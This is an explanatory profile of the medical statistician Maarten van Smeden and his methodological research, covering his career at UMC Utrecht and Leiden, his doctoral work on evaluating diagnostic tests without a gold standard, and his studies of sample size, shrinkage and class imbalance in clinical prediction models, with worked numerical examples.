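# Maarten van Smeden: career and work of a medical statistician at UMC Utrecht

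## Training, posts and current role

Maarten van Smeden is a Dutch medical statistician and epidemiologist at UMC Utrecht, the academic hospital of Utrecht University. He is associate professor of epidemiologic methods and head of the methodology research programme at its Julius Center for Health Sciences and Primary Care. According to UMC Utrecht's *Maarten van Smeden* page, he researches statistical and data science methods, focusing mostly on clinical prediction models, which are formulas or algorithms that use a patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that they have or will get a condition.

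People in this line of work call themselves methodologists. They study how medical researchers draw conclusions from patient records and whether their methods are sound. If a team reports that a new blood test catches 90% of patients with some infection, a methodologist asks how the team decided who really had the infection, which patients dropped out of the analysis, and whether another 200 patients would have produced a similar figure.

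Some of these questions can be solved with algebra, but for many the usual tool is simulation. The researcher has a computer create artificial patients, decides in advance which of them are ill, runs the method under study on the artificial data and measures how far its answers fall from the known truth. This can't be done with real patients when their true state is unknown, as it often is. Simulation results hold only for the kinds of data the researcher thought to create, so methodologists also reanalyse existing data sets and review what other teams have published.

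Much of Van Smeden's job is also ordinary collaboration. His 2026 publications listed by UMC Utrecht include a sepsis study, a paper on predicting deep vein thrombosis and a correction to an article about scoliosis in children with a chromosomal deletion. That year he also co-authored a Lancet Commission on precision health and an article on explaining neural networks that classify electrocardiograms. These publications cover different medical topics, but all involve a problem of inference.

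### From Utrecht to Leiden and back

Van Smeden took two master's degrees at Utrecht University, in statistics and epidemiology, and then a doctorate combining the two fields. His thesis dealt with how to evaluate diagnostic tests when no error-free way exists to establish who is ill. UMC Utrecht's record of it, *Diagnostic research in the absence of a gold standard* (2016), lists a publication date of 10 March 2016, as does the university's repository, but an award date of 10 February 2017. Utrecht University's speaker biography, *Maarten van Smeden*, supports the earlier date, giving 2016 as the year he finished the PhD.

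His main supervisor was Karel (Carl) Moons, and his co-supervisors were Hans Reitsma and Joris de Groot. All three had co-authored work with him by the middle of his doctorate. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, a 2013 BMJ article by Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, lists van Smeden as a "PhD fellow", Moons as professor, Reitsma as associate professor and de Groot as assistant professor. Moons and Reitsma both co-authored 2026 papers with him. Reitsma's is the sepsis study, which returns to the subject of the thesis ten years later.

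After his doctorate, van Smeden stayed at the Julius Center as a postdoctoral researcher. From 2017 to 2020 he was a senior researcher in clinical epidemiology at Leiden University Medical Center, where, according to Utrecht University, he developed statistical methods for using routinely collected healthcare data. Doctors and hospitals record such data for patient care rather than for research.

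He returned to the Julius Center in 2020 as an assistant professor. He and Laure Wynants of Maastricht University led an international team that examined how reliable the new prediction models for covid-19 were.

UMC Utrecht promoted Van Smeden to associate professor (*universitair hoofddocent*, or UHD), the Dutch rank between assistant and full professor, on 14 January 2022. He was one of 25 people appointed that day, eight of whom, including him, came from the Infection & Immunity programme. Candidates are nominated by the hospital's divisions and its strategic programmes, which are research themes that cut across the divisions, and the dean decides with advice from a promotion board. Van Smeden was appointed under the "Research" profile. According to UMC Utrecht (2022), candidates for this profile had to summarise five years of research and their plans to follow it, select their five most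 important publications, and account for funding, PhD supervision and awards. Candidates in every profile also described their leadership and collaborations.

The hospital was adding a separate profile for "Methodology & Technology" at the time. In the list that UMC Utrecht (2022) published, one person received that profile, but van Smeden did not. He qualified on the same terms as the cancer researchers and immunologists on the list, which suggests, but hardly proves, that the hospital treated research into methods as research in its own right rather than a support service.

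### The current role

As of late October 2026, van Smeden was still an associate professor and headed the Julius Center's methodology research programme. On Bluesky, van Smeden (2025) also lists "team lead health data science" and director of the hospital's AI Methods Lab among his roles. He shares the directorship with Olaf Cremer, a professor of intensive care, according to UMC Utrecht's *AI Methods Lab* page.

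Van Smeden's research group is made up of statisticians, computer scientists, epidemiologists, ethicists, medical doctors and physicists. UMC Utrecht's *Methods for AI and data science* page divides their work into seven areas and lists Van Smeden under prediction modelling and machine learning, together with Wouter van Amsterdam. The other areas are causal inference, which separates a treatment's effects from what merely accompanies it; clinical trials that can change course while they run; extracting information from written notes; handling the streams of measurements from smart watches; assessing whether AI tools are worth their cost; and fairness and ethics.

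### A risk score for a swollen leg

A small example with invented figures can introduce the measures central to work like van Smeden's. A general practitioner sees patients with a painful, swollen calf. Most have nothing dangerous, but some have deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein that can break loose and travel to the lungs. An ultrasound scan is the reference standard, the procedure that determines who counts as having the disease. We assume for now that the scan is never wrong, which would make it a gold standard.

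Out of 1,000 such patients, 200 have a clot. The *prevalence*, the share of the group with the disease, is therefore 20%.

The practitioner has a quick blood test that comes back positive or negative. It is positive in 180 of the 200 patients with a clot, so its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease who test positive, is 90%. It is negative in 480 of the 800 patients without a clot, so its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease who test negative, is 60%.

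Neither figure is what the patient wants to know. A patient with a positive result wants the chance of having a clot, and that depends on prevalence as well. In this group 500 people test positive (180 rightly, 320 wrongly), which makes the chance 180 in 500, or 36%. Written out, with all quantities as fractions:

chance of disease after a positive test = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

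For the same test in a practice where only 5% of such patients have a clot, the formula gives about 11%, assuming sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

A *diagnostic test* like this one produces a result from a single measurement or procedure. A *prediction model* combines several pieces of information, often including test results, into a probability. A simple model for the swollen leg might add up a score:

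score = −3.7 + 0.7 (if the swelling is marked) + 0.8 (if the patient has cancer) + 2.6 (if the blood test is positive)

and turn it into a probability with the logistic formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which keeps the answer between 0 and 1. The numbers attached to the patient's characteristics are the model's coefficients. A patient with none of the three features gets a probability of about 2%. Marked swelling and a positive test bring it to 40%, and cancer on top of those to 60%. Because this model estimates whether a clot is present now, it is diagnostic; one that estimated the chance of a clot in the coming year would be prognostic.

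If the practitioner sends everyone above 8% for a scan, the model behaves like a test, with its own sensitivity and specificity. Lowering the cut-off catches more clots but also sends more healthy people for scans.

Researchers judge the predicted probabilities by their discrimination and calibration. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic. For a model that predicts clots, this is the share of all possible pairs of one patient with a clot and one without in which the patient with the clot got the higher probability. Random guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. *Calibration* is how well the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 patients with a prediction of 40% have a clot.

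A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Halving every probability that the score above produces leaves the ranking, and therefore the c-statistic, unchanged. But a patient with cancer, marked swelling and a negative blood test, whose risk is 10%, would be given a risk of 5%, fall below the practitioner's cut-off and go home without a scan.

Researchers estimate the coefficients from data on earlier patients. A model *overfits* when it picks up chance patterns in those data, which makes its predictions for new patients too extreme. Suppose the researchers had only 60 patients, of whom five had cancer, and four of those five happened to have a clot. The coefficient for cancer might come out at 2.3 when the right value is 0.8. The patient with all three features would then get a probability of 87% instead of 60%. The researchers couldn't detect the mistake from the 60 patients, because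 the model fits them very well.

*Internal validation* tests a model by reusing its development data, and the bootstrap is a common way to do it. The researcher draws a new sample of 60 from the original 60 patients, putting each one back after the draw so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and rebuilds the model on that sample. The rebuilt model will usually perform better on the new sample than on the original 60, and the average gap over several hundred repetitions estimates how much the first performance figure was inflated.

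*External validation* tests the model on patients from another place or time. It can reveal problems that reusing the old data won't. A laboratory in another town may use a different version of the blood test, or doctors there may have a different idea of what "marked" swelling is. Clots may also be rarer there for reasons that the three features don't capture. The model's probabilities will then be too high, even if the developers had thousands of patients and avoided overfitting.

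## Doctoral research: judging a test without a gold standard

The swollen-leg example assumed that the ultrasound scan was never wrong, but for many diseases no procedure is close to that accurate. Chlamydia, for example, often causes no symptoms, and every test for it is sometimes wrong. If researchers treat one of these tests as the truth, its errors distort the results of any new test they compare with it. When the new test correctly finds an infection that the old one missed, researchers would count that result as a false positive, so a better test can look worse than the one it might replace.

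Van Smeden's thesis, *Diagnostic research in the absence of a gold standard*, examines two common ways to evaluate a test without one, which combine several imperfect tests either by a fixed rule or by a statistical model. His supervisors, Moons, Reitsma and de Groot, had already worked on related problems. Reitsma had co-written a 2007 review of methods for evaluating tests without a gold standard, and in 2011 all three had compared ways of correcting for patients who never get the reference test.

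### Composite reference standards

A composite reference standard is a fixed rule that combines the results of two or more imperfect tests into one diagnosis. Naaktgeboren and colleagues, including van Smeden, describe a study of a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection. The traditional reference was culture, but the study's researchers thought it missed some cases, so they counted a patient as infected if either culture or microscopy was positive. This is the "any positive" rule. The stricter "all positive" rule would have required both to be positive.

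The choice of rule can change the test's estimated accuracy considerably. In the article's example of 100 patients, which is based on this study, the rapid test has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 98% under the any-positive rule. The same test results give 96% and 80% under the all-positive rule.

In an invented example that shows where the errors come from, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. Two component tests each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent. A patient counts as diseased if either test is positive.

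- Both tests miss a diseased patient with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The composite therefore finds 91 of the 100 diseased patients.
- Both tests clear a healthy patient with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The composite therefore labels about 88 of the 900 healthy patients as diseased.
- In total 91 + 88 = 179 patients count as diseased, an apparent prevalence of about 18% instead of 10%.

A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, whose errors are also independent of the others, would be positive in about 73 of the 91 truly diseased patients and about 9 of the 88 healthy patients mislabelled as diseased. Its apparent sensitivity would be 82 out of 179, or about 46%. The estimate is too low because nearly half the "diseased" group is healthy, and the test's correct negative results in those patients are counted as false negatives.

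The same arithmetic for other reference standards gives the following figures, with every component test as accurate as the first two:

| Reference standard | Apparent prevalence | New test's apparent sensitivity | New test's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| One component test | 12% | 53% | 88% |
| Two tests, either positive | 18% | 46% | 89% |
| Three tests, any positive | 23% | 40% | 90% |
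| Two tests, both positive | 5% | 77% | 86% |

Adding a second and then a third component test makes the estimated sensitivity worse, even though each adds information. The all-positive rule looks much better here, but only because the disease is rare. If half the patients had the disease, that rule would put the new test's specificity at 66%, and the any-positive rule would put its sensitivity at 73% rather than 46%. Two hospitals using the same tests and the same rule could therefore publish very different figures if the disease were more common at one of them.

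Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, worked out the algebra for the any-positive rule, with chlamydia testing as their motivating case. They concluded that such a composite is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test only if every component test has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the new test's. With perfect specificity, the illustration would not include the 88 healthy patients, and the new test would be positive in 73 of 91, the correct 80%.

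When the second condition fails, the composite can instead overstate the new test's accuracy. Suppose that whatever triggers the component tests in those 88 healthy patients, perhaps a harmless related organism, also triggers the new test. The new test still has a specificity of 90%, but almost all of its false positives are now patients whom the composite has also mislabelled. Its apparent sensitivity rises to 90% and its apparent specificity to 99%, both higher than the true values. This is an extreme case, but it shows that researchers can't safely treat accuracy estimates from a composite as lower limits.

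In *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, Dendukuri and colleagues (2018) presented these objections to the BMJ's general medical readership. Van Smeden and his three supervisors were among the co-authors. One example in the paper is a composite from a South African study of children with symptoms of tuberculosis, in which a positive culture, smear, chest X-ray or skin test was enough for a child to count as a case. Dendukuri and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians use similar rules to decide whom to treat. But they argue that doctors, unlike researchers, have to decide one way or the other, and that clinicians know their rules are imperfect, while researchers tend to treat the composite as free of error.

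That was a change of emphasis from 2013, when four of the same people wrote in the same journal about how to use composites properly. They said that composites can't remove the bias altogether, but valued them for being transparent and reproducible, because anyone can see how each patient got a diagnosis and apply the rule again. They wanted researchers to fix the rule before the study, choose component tests that measure different biological aspects of the disease, and give all patients the same tests.

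The last requirement excludes two practices that often go by the same name. In differential verification, some patients get a different reference standard from others, such as a scan for those who test positive and a follow-up visit for the rest. In discrepant analysis, researchers recheck only the patients in whom the new test and the reference disagree. This can only increase the agreement, so it makes the new test look better than it is.

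The 2013 article's most useful advice may be that researchers should report how many patients had each combination of component results, split by the result of the new test. With those counts, a reader who distrusts the rule can try another or fit a latent class model.

### Latent class models

A latent class model treats each patient's true disease status as unobserved and assumes that each patient belongs to one of two classes, diseased or healthy. It uses the frequency of each pattern of test results to estimate the size of the classes and the accuracy of every test, including the new one.

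Let π be the prevalence, Seⱼ and Spⱼ the sensitivity and specificity of test j, and yⱼ its result, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. In the standard two-class model, the probability of a pattern of results is

P(pattern) = π × ∏ Seⱼ^yⱼ (1 − Seⱼ)^(1 − yⱼ) + (1 − π) × ∏ (1 − Spⱼ)^yⱼ Spⱼ^(1 − yⱼ)

where ∏ means multiplying over all the tests. The first term is the chance of being diseased and showing the pattern, the second the chance of being healthy and showing it. If n(pattern) patients show each pattern, the log-likelihood is

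log L = Σ n(pattern) × log P(pattern)

and the usual estimates are the values of π, Se and Sp that make it as large as possible. (A Bayesian version combines the likelihood with outside information, such as earlier estimates of a test's accuracy.) The likelihood stays the same if the two classes swap places, so the researcher has to decide which of them is the diseased one.

In the illustration, all three tests are positive in about 39 of 1,000 patients (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.039), and nearly all of these patients are diseased. About 43 patients are positive on the first component test only, and about 10% of them are diseased. The any-positive rule classifies both groups as diseased. The latent class model distinguishes the two patterns of results and, given the expected count for each pattern, recovers the true prevalence, sensitivities and specificities exactly.

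It can do so because the errors in the illustration are independent, as multiplying the probabilities within each class assumes. Among diseased patients, a miss by one test must not make a miss by another more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among the healthy. This assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, two tests for the same organism will both tend to miss patients who carry very little of it.

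In the extreme case, the two component tests always agree, though each still has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. The model can then account for the lack of disagreement only by estimating that both tests are perfect. It fits the data perfectly with a prevalence of 11.5% and a sensitivity of 53% for the new test, the same estimates the researcher would get by using one component test as a gold standard.

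### Why a good fit proves little

The data can expose such a mistake only if they supply more freely varying counts than the model has parameters. Three tests give 2³ = 8 possible patterns of results, and because the counts for these patterns must add up to the number of patients, only seven are free to vary. The model also has seven parameters (one prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities), which leaves no degrees of freedom to check the fit.

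Two tests give only three free counts for estimating five parameters. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of 93 specimens from foot wounds, had this problem. With two tests, many sets of values fitted equally well, and the estimates depended on the starting point of the calculation. Adding a third test, a stain viewed under the microscope, gave definite estimates, including a sensitivity of 100% for the PCR test. But the standard model with three tests can't be used to check the assumption behind such estimates.

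Four tests produce 16 patterns and 15 free counts for nine parameters, which leaves six degrees of freedom. The researcher can now compare the model's predicted counts with the observed ones. A large gap means that something is wrong, often the independence assumption.

Van Smeden's systematic review, *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), covered 64 studies that used these models, 59% of them in infectious disease. Use of the models had risen sharply over the previous decade. In 61% of the applications, the results relied on a model with two classes that assumed test results were independent within each class. 28% of the studies reported nothing that would let a reader check the model's assumptions or performance.

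Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) then showed in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* that more diligent reporting would have solved only part of the problem. They simulated data in which the errors were not independent, with scenarios modelled on three real studies, then fitted the standard two-class model and counted how often goodness-of-fit tests detected the misfit. At the sample sizes usual in diagnostic research, the tests had too little power to detect violations large enough to matter, so a researcher could run the recommended check, pass it and still publish biased estimates.

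Another problem is that the usual checks rely on an approximation that holds when every pattern occurs reasonably often. Six tests have 64 patterns, so a study of 200 patients averages about three per pattern, and many patterns have none. The simulations showed that the approximation becomes unreliable with such sparse data. A parametric bootstrap did better. The researcher generates many artificial data sets from the fitted model, measures the misfit in each, and checks whether the misfit in the real data is unusually large by comparison. Three studies provide limited evidence of what is typical, but low power is unsurprising in small studies, and the bootstrap can't make up for having too few patients.

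Researchers can respond by letting the model include dependence between tests. Four tests form six pairs, and each pair may be dependent among the diseased, among the healthy or both. That makes 12 possible extra parameters but only six degrees of freedom are available, so the researcher has to choose which dependences to allow. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues at Newcastle (2019), cites studies in which models with different dependence structures all fitted well but gave different sensitivities and specificities, so the data alone could not show which to believe.

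The thesis therefore warns that composites can cause large biases and that latent class analysis "should be used with caution". It suggests improving latent class analysis by augmenting the diagnostic test data. The counting argument shows why this could help, since a fourth test adds eight free counts and only two parameters. A definitive but invasive procedure in a random subset of patients would help more, because in those patients the researcher could see directly whether the tests fail together.

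The 2018 BMJ article goes further and recommends latent class models that allow for dependence between tests, in preference to composite reference standards. That seems right where researchers have several tests and some knowledge of how they fail. With three tests and no such knowledge, the model's advantage is much less clear, because its errors are harder to see than those of a composite, which anyone can recalculate. Hudak, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*, still describe the independence assumption as typical, and often unrealistic, in studies that pool results on pairs of tests.

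### Keeping the doubt in the diagnosis

Van Smeden later took up a third approach, in which a panel of experts reviews each patient's results and decides whether they have the disease. Kevin Jenniskens, a doctoral student of Moons, led the work. *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards* (Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2019), with van Smeden as last author, used simulations to show that a panel also produces biased estimates if it must answer yes or no for every patient.

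Their opening example has 1,000 people, 400 of them diseased, and a new test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The panel sees the results of two component tests with independent errors, one with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% and the other with 90%. The probability of disease is 96% if both component tests are positive, 60% if only the better one is, 23% if only the weaker one is, and 2% if neither is. If the panel diagnoses disease whenever it is more likely than not, the new test appears to have a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 76%. This bias arises even when the panel judges the probabilities correctly, because it records a 60% chance of disease as "yes" and a 23% chance as "no".

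The obvious remedy is to ask the experts for the probabilities themselves, but the result depends on how one uses them. Counting a patient with a 60% probability as 0.6 of a diseased person gives 69% and 73%, slightly worse than the forced verdicts, because the panel formed its probabilities without seeing the new test. It is better to plot the share of patients in each group who test positive on the new test against the probability of disease. The shares, 78%, 56%, 34% and 21%, lie on a straight line, and extending it gives the correct figures of 80% for certain disease and 20% for certain health. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated and, as before, the new test's errors are independent of the panel's information.

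Real experts may not be well calibrated. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated 1,944 scenarios in which experts gave probabilities, sometimes inconsistent or overconfident, which a cut-off then turned into diagnoses. For a new test with a true sensitivity of 80%, the estimates ranged from 60% to 77% when the panel had four component tests that were 80% accurate, and from 49% to 73% when these were 70% accurate. Better component tests reduced the bias, but increasing the number of experts from two to ten or the number of patients from 100 to 1,000 made no difference on average.

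Few diagnostic studies that use expert panels collect the information needed for a probabilistic analysis. According to the review *Expert panel as reference standard procedure*, only 5% recorded how much doubt the experts still had about each patient.

In the SPACE study of sepsis in the emergency room, experts estimated the probability that each patient had sepsis. Jenniskens describes this in the 2019 thesis *Evaluation of prediction models and diagnostic tests*, where one chapter compares accuracy estimates based on these probabilities with those based on forced verdicts. "Estimating diagnostic accuracy under uncertainty about disease status", which is on UMC Utrecht's list of van Smeden's 2026 publications, appears to have grown out of that chapter. Jenniskens is the first author, and the co-authors include Naaktgeboren, who led the 2013 guidance on composites, and Dendukuri, who led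 the 2018 case against them. The article appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* and drew a commentary. Jenniskens and Reitsma published a reply the same year, according to UMC Utrecht's *Kevin Jenniskens* page.

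## How much data a prediction model needs, and how good the data must be

### Ten events per variable

The 60 patients in the swollen-leg example were too few for a model with three predictors. Researchers have long used the rule of thumb that a logistic regression needs at least ten events per variable (EPV). Events are patients in the rarer outcome category, here those with a clot. Variables are the coefficients researchers consider estimating, including any they later drop from the model. One characteristic can need more than one coefficient. For example, a tumour grade with three levels needs two. If 20% of patients have a clot, 60 patients supply 12 events for three coefficients, an EPV of 4. The rule would require 30 events, and therefore 150 patients.

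Even this simple rule is easy to misapply. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss*, a study of patients having major surgery on the upper digestive tract, based its sample size on ten patients per variable rather than ten events. Only 18 of its 115 patients had lost a relevant amount of muscle, which left about three events per variable.

Van Smeden objected to the rule itself in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016), written with his three former supervisors and two statisticians at Oxford, Douglas Altman and Gary Collins. Collins, a professor of medical statistics who has since moved to Birmingham, became one of his most regular co-authors. The paper started from three well-known simulation studies that contradicted each other. One, from 1996, had found no major problems above an EPV of 10. Another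 found severe problems mainly between 2 and 4, and the third found substantial problems even above 10.

To find out why, they simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 data sets each and fitted the correct model every time. The estimated coefficients were on average too far from zero, with no abrupt change at an EPV of 10. In the scenarios with two predictors, the average exaggeration was 8.4% at an EPV of 6 to 10, 4.8% at 12 to 18 and 2.9% at 20 to 30. With a single predictor, a little remained even at an EPV of 150. Adding patients without the outcome also reduced the exaggeration, although it does not change the EPV.

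Much of the disagreement between the older studies came from a problem called separation. Suppose that all five cancer patients in the swollen-leg data had a clot. The model would then fit better the larger the coefficient for cancer, so no finite value is best, and the software stops at some arbitrary large number. Separation is common in small data sets, and simulation researchers had usually discarded the affected data sets or failed to notice them. In one scenario with a true coefficient of 1.39, the average error ranged from 0.19 to 41 depending only on how van Smeden and his colleagues detected and removed the separated data sets. Firth's correction, a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite, brought the error close to zero.

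The paper's argument was about coefficients, and it left open whether following the rule makes a model's predictions reliable. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins studied predictions that year by resampling more than two million general-practice records. In *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* (2016), they concluded that the EPV alone does not determine how many patients a model needs.

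Van Smeden, Moons and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*, then ran a much larger simulation, with 4,032 scenarios and 5,000 runs of each. They varied the EPV from 3 to 50, the share of patients with the outcome from a half to a sixteenth, and the number of predictors from 4 to 12, among other things. In every run they built nine models by different methods and tested them on a large new data set. Finally they calculated how much of the variation in performance between scenarios one could explain by knowing the EPV alone, and how much by knowing the number of patients, the share with the outcome and the number of predictors separately. For ordinary logistic regression the results were:

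| Measure of performance in new patients | Explained by EPV alone | Explained by the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the predicted probabilities | 43% | 99% |
| Absolute error of the predicted probabilities | 36% | 99% |
| Loss of discrimination | 63% | 70% |
| Calibration slope | 62% | 69% |

The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too extreme. To calculate it, a researcher fits a logistic regression to the outcomes of new patients, with the original model's score as the only predictor. The slope is the coefficient of that score. A slope of 1 is ideal, and anything lower is a sign of overfitting.

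Van Smeden and colleagues concluded that EPV is not an appropriate criterion. The rule's users could object that they adopted it to prevent overfitting, and on that measure, in the bottom row of the table, EPV alone does nearly as well as the three factors. The wide gap in the first two rows is largely due to how one measures error. As an outcome becomes rarer, EPV falls, but errors in percentage points also shrink because all the probabilities are small. An error of two points matters much more for a risk of 3% than for a risk of 40%. Van Smeden and colleagues themselves warn that planning based on prediction error alone could lead to poor calibration and discrimination when the outcome is very rare.

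Users of the rule could also cite *A simulation study of sample size* (2015), in which Wynants, Bouwmeester, Moons and colleagues recommended an EPV of at least 10 for data from several hospitals, and up to 50 if researchers used the data to select the predictors. The rule is also practical because nobody has to guess in advance how well the model will perform.

These replies reasonably support EPV as a rough warning sign, but they give weaker support to the threshold of ten, since more than a third of the variation in calibration slope remains unexplained. The 2019 paper proposed that researchers decide how much prediction error is acceptable for their application and calculate the sample size from that. For instance, with 400 patients, eight predictors and an outcome in one patient in four, predictions from ordinary logistic regression would be off by 4.5 percentage points on average. That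 study would satisfy the old rule, since 100 events for eight predictors give an EPV of 12.5 (the paper says 20). Whether an error of 4.5 points is acceptable depends on how the doctor will use the prediction.

### The criteria of Riley and colleagues

Richard Riley, a professor of biostatistics then at Keele University and now at Birmingham, had commented on a draft of that paper and was working on the same problem. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2019) derived a formula based on overfitting. Moons and Collins were co-authors, but van Smeden was not. In March 2020, *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, BMJ) combined the two lines of work into a four-step procedure. The article credits Riley and van Smeden with leading the methodology behind it. In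 it, Riley, Ensor and colleagues admit that they too had justified sample sizes with the ten-events rule.

The step that usually decides the answer is the shrinkage criterion:

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of patients, p the number of candidate predictor parameters, and ln the natural logarithm. S is the shrinkage factor; multiplying the coefficients by it would undo the overfitting. The recommended target is 0.9, which means the coefficients are about 10% too large. R² is the Cox-Snell R², which measures how much better the model fits than one that gives every patient the same risk. The researcher has to supply the value expected in new patients.

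The formula follows from three relations. Let G² be the likelihood ratio statistic, twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the predictors.

- A useless predictor still raises G² by about 1 on average, by chance. With p parameters, about p of the total is noise, which gives S = 1 − p/G².
- In the development data, R² comes out as 1 − e^(−G²/n).
- That value is too optimistic, and multiplying it by S gives the R² to expect in new patients. So G² = −n × ln(1 − R²/S).

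Putting the last expression for G² into the first relation and solving for n gives the criterion.

With S = 0.9, the first relation requires G² to be ten times p, so a model with 20 parameters needs a G² of 200. If R² is 0.10, each patient contributes −ln(1 − 0.10/0.9) = 0.118 on average, and it takes about 1,700 patients to reach 200. If R² is 0.05, each patient contributes 0.057 on average, and it takes about 3,500.

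Suppose 10% of patients have the outcome. The stronger model then needs 170 events, an EPV of 8.5, and the weaker one needs 350 events, an EPV of 17.5. If 30% had the outcome, the stronger model's 1,700 patients would give an EPV of about 25. All three studies would have the same expected overfitting, so no single EPV can be right for every model.

An R² of 0.10 is better than it sounds, because the maximum for a yes-or-no outcome is well below 1. When 10% of patients have the outcome, the maximum is 0.48, so this model would achieve about a fifth of what is possible.

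The other steps set requirements of their own, and the largest answer counts. For 20 parameters and an outcome in 10% of patients they work out as follows:

| Requirement | Patients needed if R² = 0.10 | Patients needed if R² = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points | 139 | 139 |
| Keep the average error of the predictions to 5 points | about 520 | about 520 |
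| Shrinkage factor of 0.9 | about 1,700 | about 3,500 |
| Overstate the model's fit by at most 0.05 | about 780 | about 800 |

The fit in the last row is R² divided by its maximum possible value. The second row comes from van Smeden's 2019 simulations. An average error of 5 percentage points is a lenient limit when the average risk is only 10%, which is one reason this requirement rarely determines the required sample size for uncommon outcomes.

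The new criteria can require a smaller or a larger sample than the old ten-events rule. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model for pre-eclampsia, which they take to affect about 5% of pregnancies. With 30 candidate parameters and an R² of 0.05, the criteria require 5,249 women, an EPV of 8.75, while the ten-events rule would require 6,000. With 20 candidate parameters, the criteria require 3,500. In another of their examples, a model for clots that recur after treatment stops, the required EPV is 23.

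Researchers have to guess R² before the model exists, and halving the guess doubles the required sample size. The article recommends a low value, based on earlier models where they exist. Researchers can also apply a formula as mechanically as the rule it replaced. *Nutritional risk and cancer pain as determinants of radiotherapy-induced severe lymphocytopenia* reports a required minimum of 119 patients for three predictors, with an R² of 0.10 and a shrinkage factor of 0.9. The researchers had 97. They noted that their EPV of 13.7 met the old rule and went ahead, describing the analysis as exploratory. The shrinkage criterion actually gives 255 patients for those inputs, and the researchers had counted only the predictors in the final model rather than all the candidates.

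### Two popular repairs

Researchers who can't get more patients often use shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards zero to make predictions less extreme. In the 2019 simulations, shrinkage improved predictions on average. Ben Van Calster, a methodologist at KU Leuven in Belgium who also had a post in Leiden, wanted to know how it performs in a single data set, since that is all a research team has.

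In *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (2020), Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues compared ordinary logistic regression with several kinds of shrinkage in 60 scenarios of 1,000 runs each. Shrinkage again improved the calibration slope on average, but it often made the slope vary more from one data set to the next. Worse, the amount of shrinkage a method applied was usually negatively correlated with the amount needed.

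The relation S = 1 − p/G² helps to explain this odd result. Researchers have to estimate the shrinkage from the same small sample as the coefficients. If the predictors look strong by chance, G² is high and the correction is mild, just when the coefficients are most exaggerated. With three predictors, for example, a G² of 10 gives a shrinkage factor of 0.7, while a G² of 30 gives 0.9. Firth's correction was the exception, but it shrank the coefficients only a little.

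The paper's example is an ovarian cancer model whose developers considered 52 parameters with data on 191 cancers, an EPV of 3.7. In 312 other patients, the model had a calibration slope of 1.09 without any shrinkage, although such a low EPV would lead one to expect heavy overfitting. A standard shrinkage factor would have moved the slope to 1.22, further from the ideal of 1. Both slopes are uncertain because only 75 of these patients had cancer. Shrinkage is still worth using, since it helps more often than it hurts, but the example shows that a team can't use it to justify a small sample.

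The other repair is for rare outcomes. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is right 99% of the time. Many people who build prediction models see this "class imbalance" as a defect in the data. Before fitting the model, they correct it by discarding healthy patients, duplicating ill ones or generating artificial ill ones with a technique called SMOTE.

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, with Van Calster as last author, tested all three on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, 20% of which were malignant. Balancing the data did not improve discrimination, with a c-statistic of 0.79 to 0.80, and made calibration much worse. Going from 20% to 50% malignant changes the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, so a logistic model fitted to the balanced data multiplies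 every patient's odds by about four. A woman whose risk is 10% gets a prediction of 31%. The measured errors were close to this, with predicted odds 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, balancing would multiply the odds by 99.

If doctors referred every woman with a predicted risk above 50%, they would find only 31% of the cancers using the original model, and 69% to 75% using the models trained on balanced data. Lowering the original model's cut-off to 19% had much the same effect as balancing, and left the probabilities intact for doctors who prefer another cut-off.

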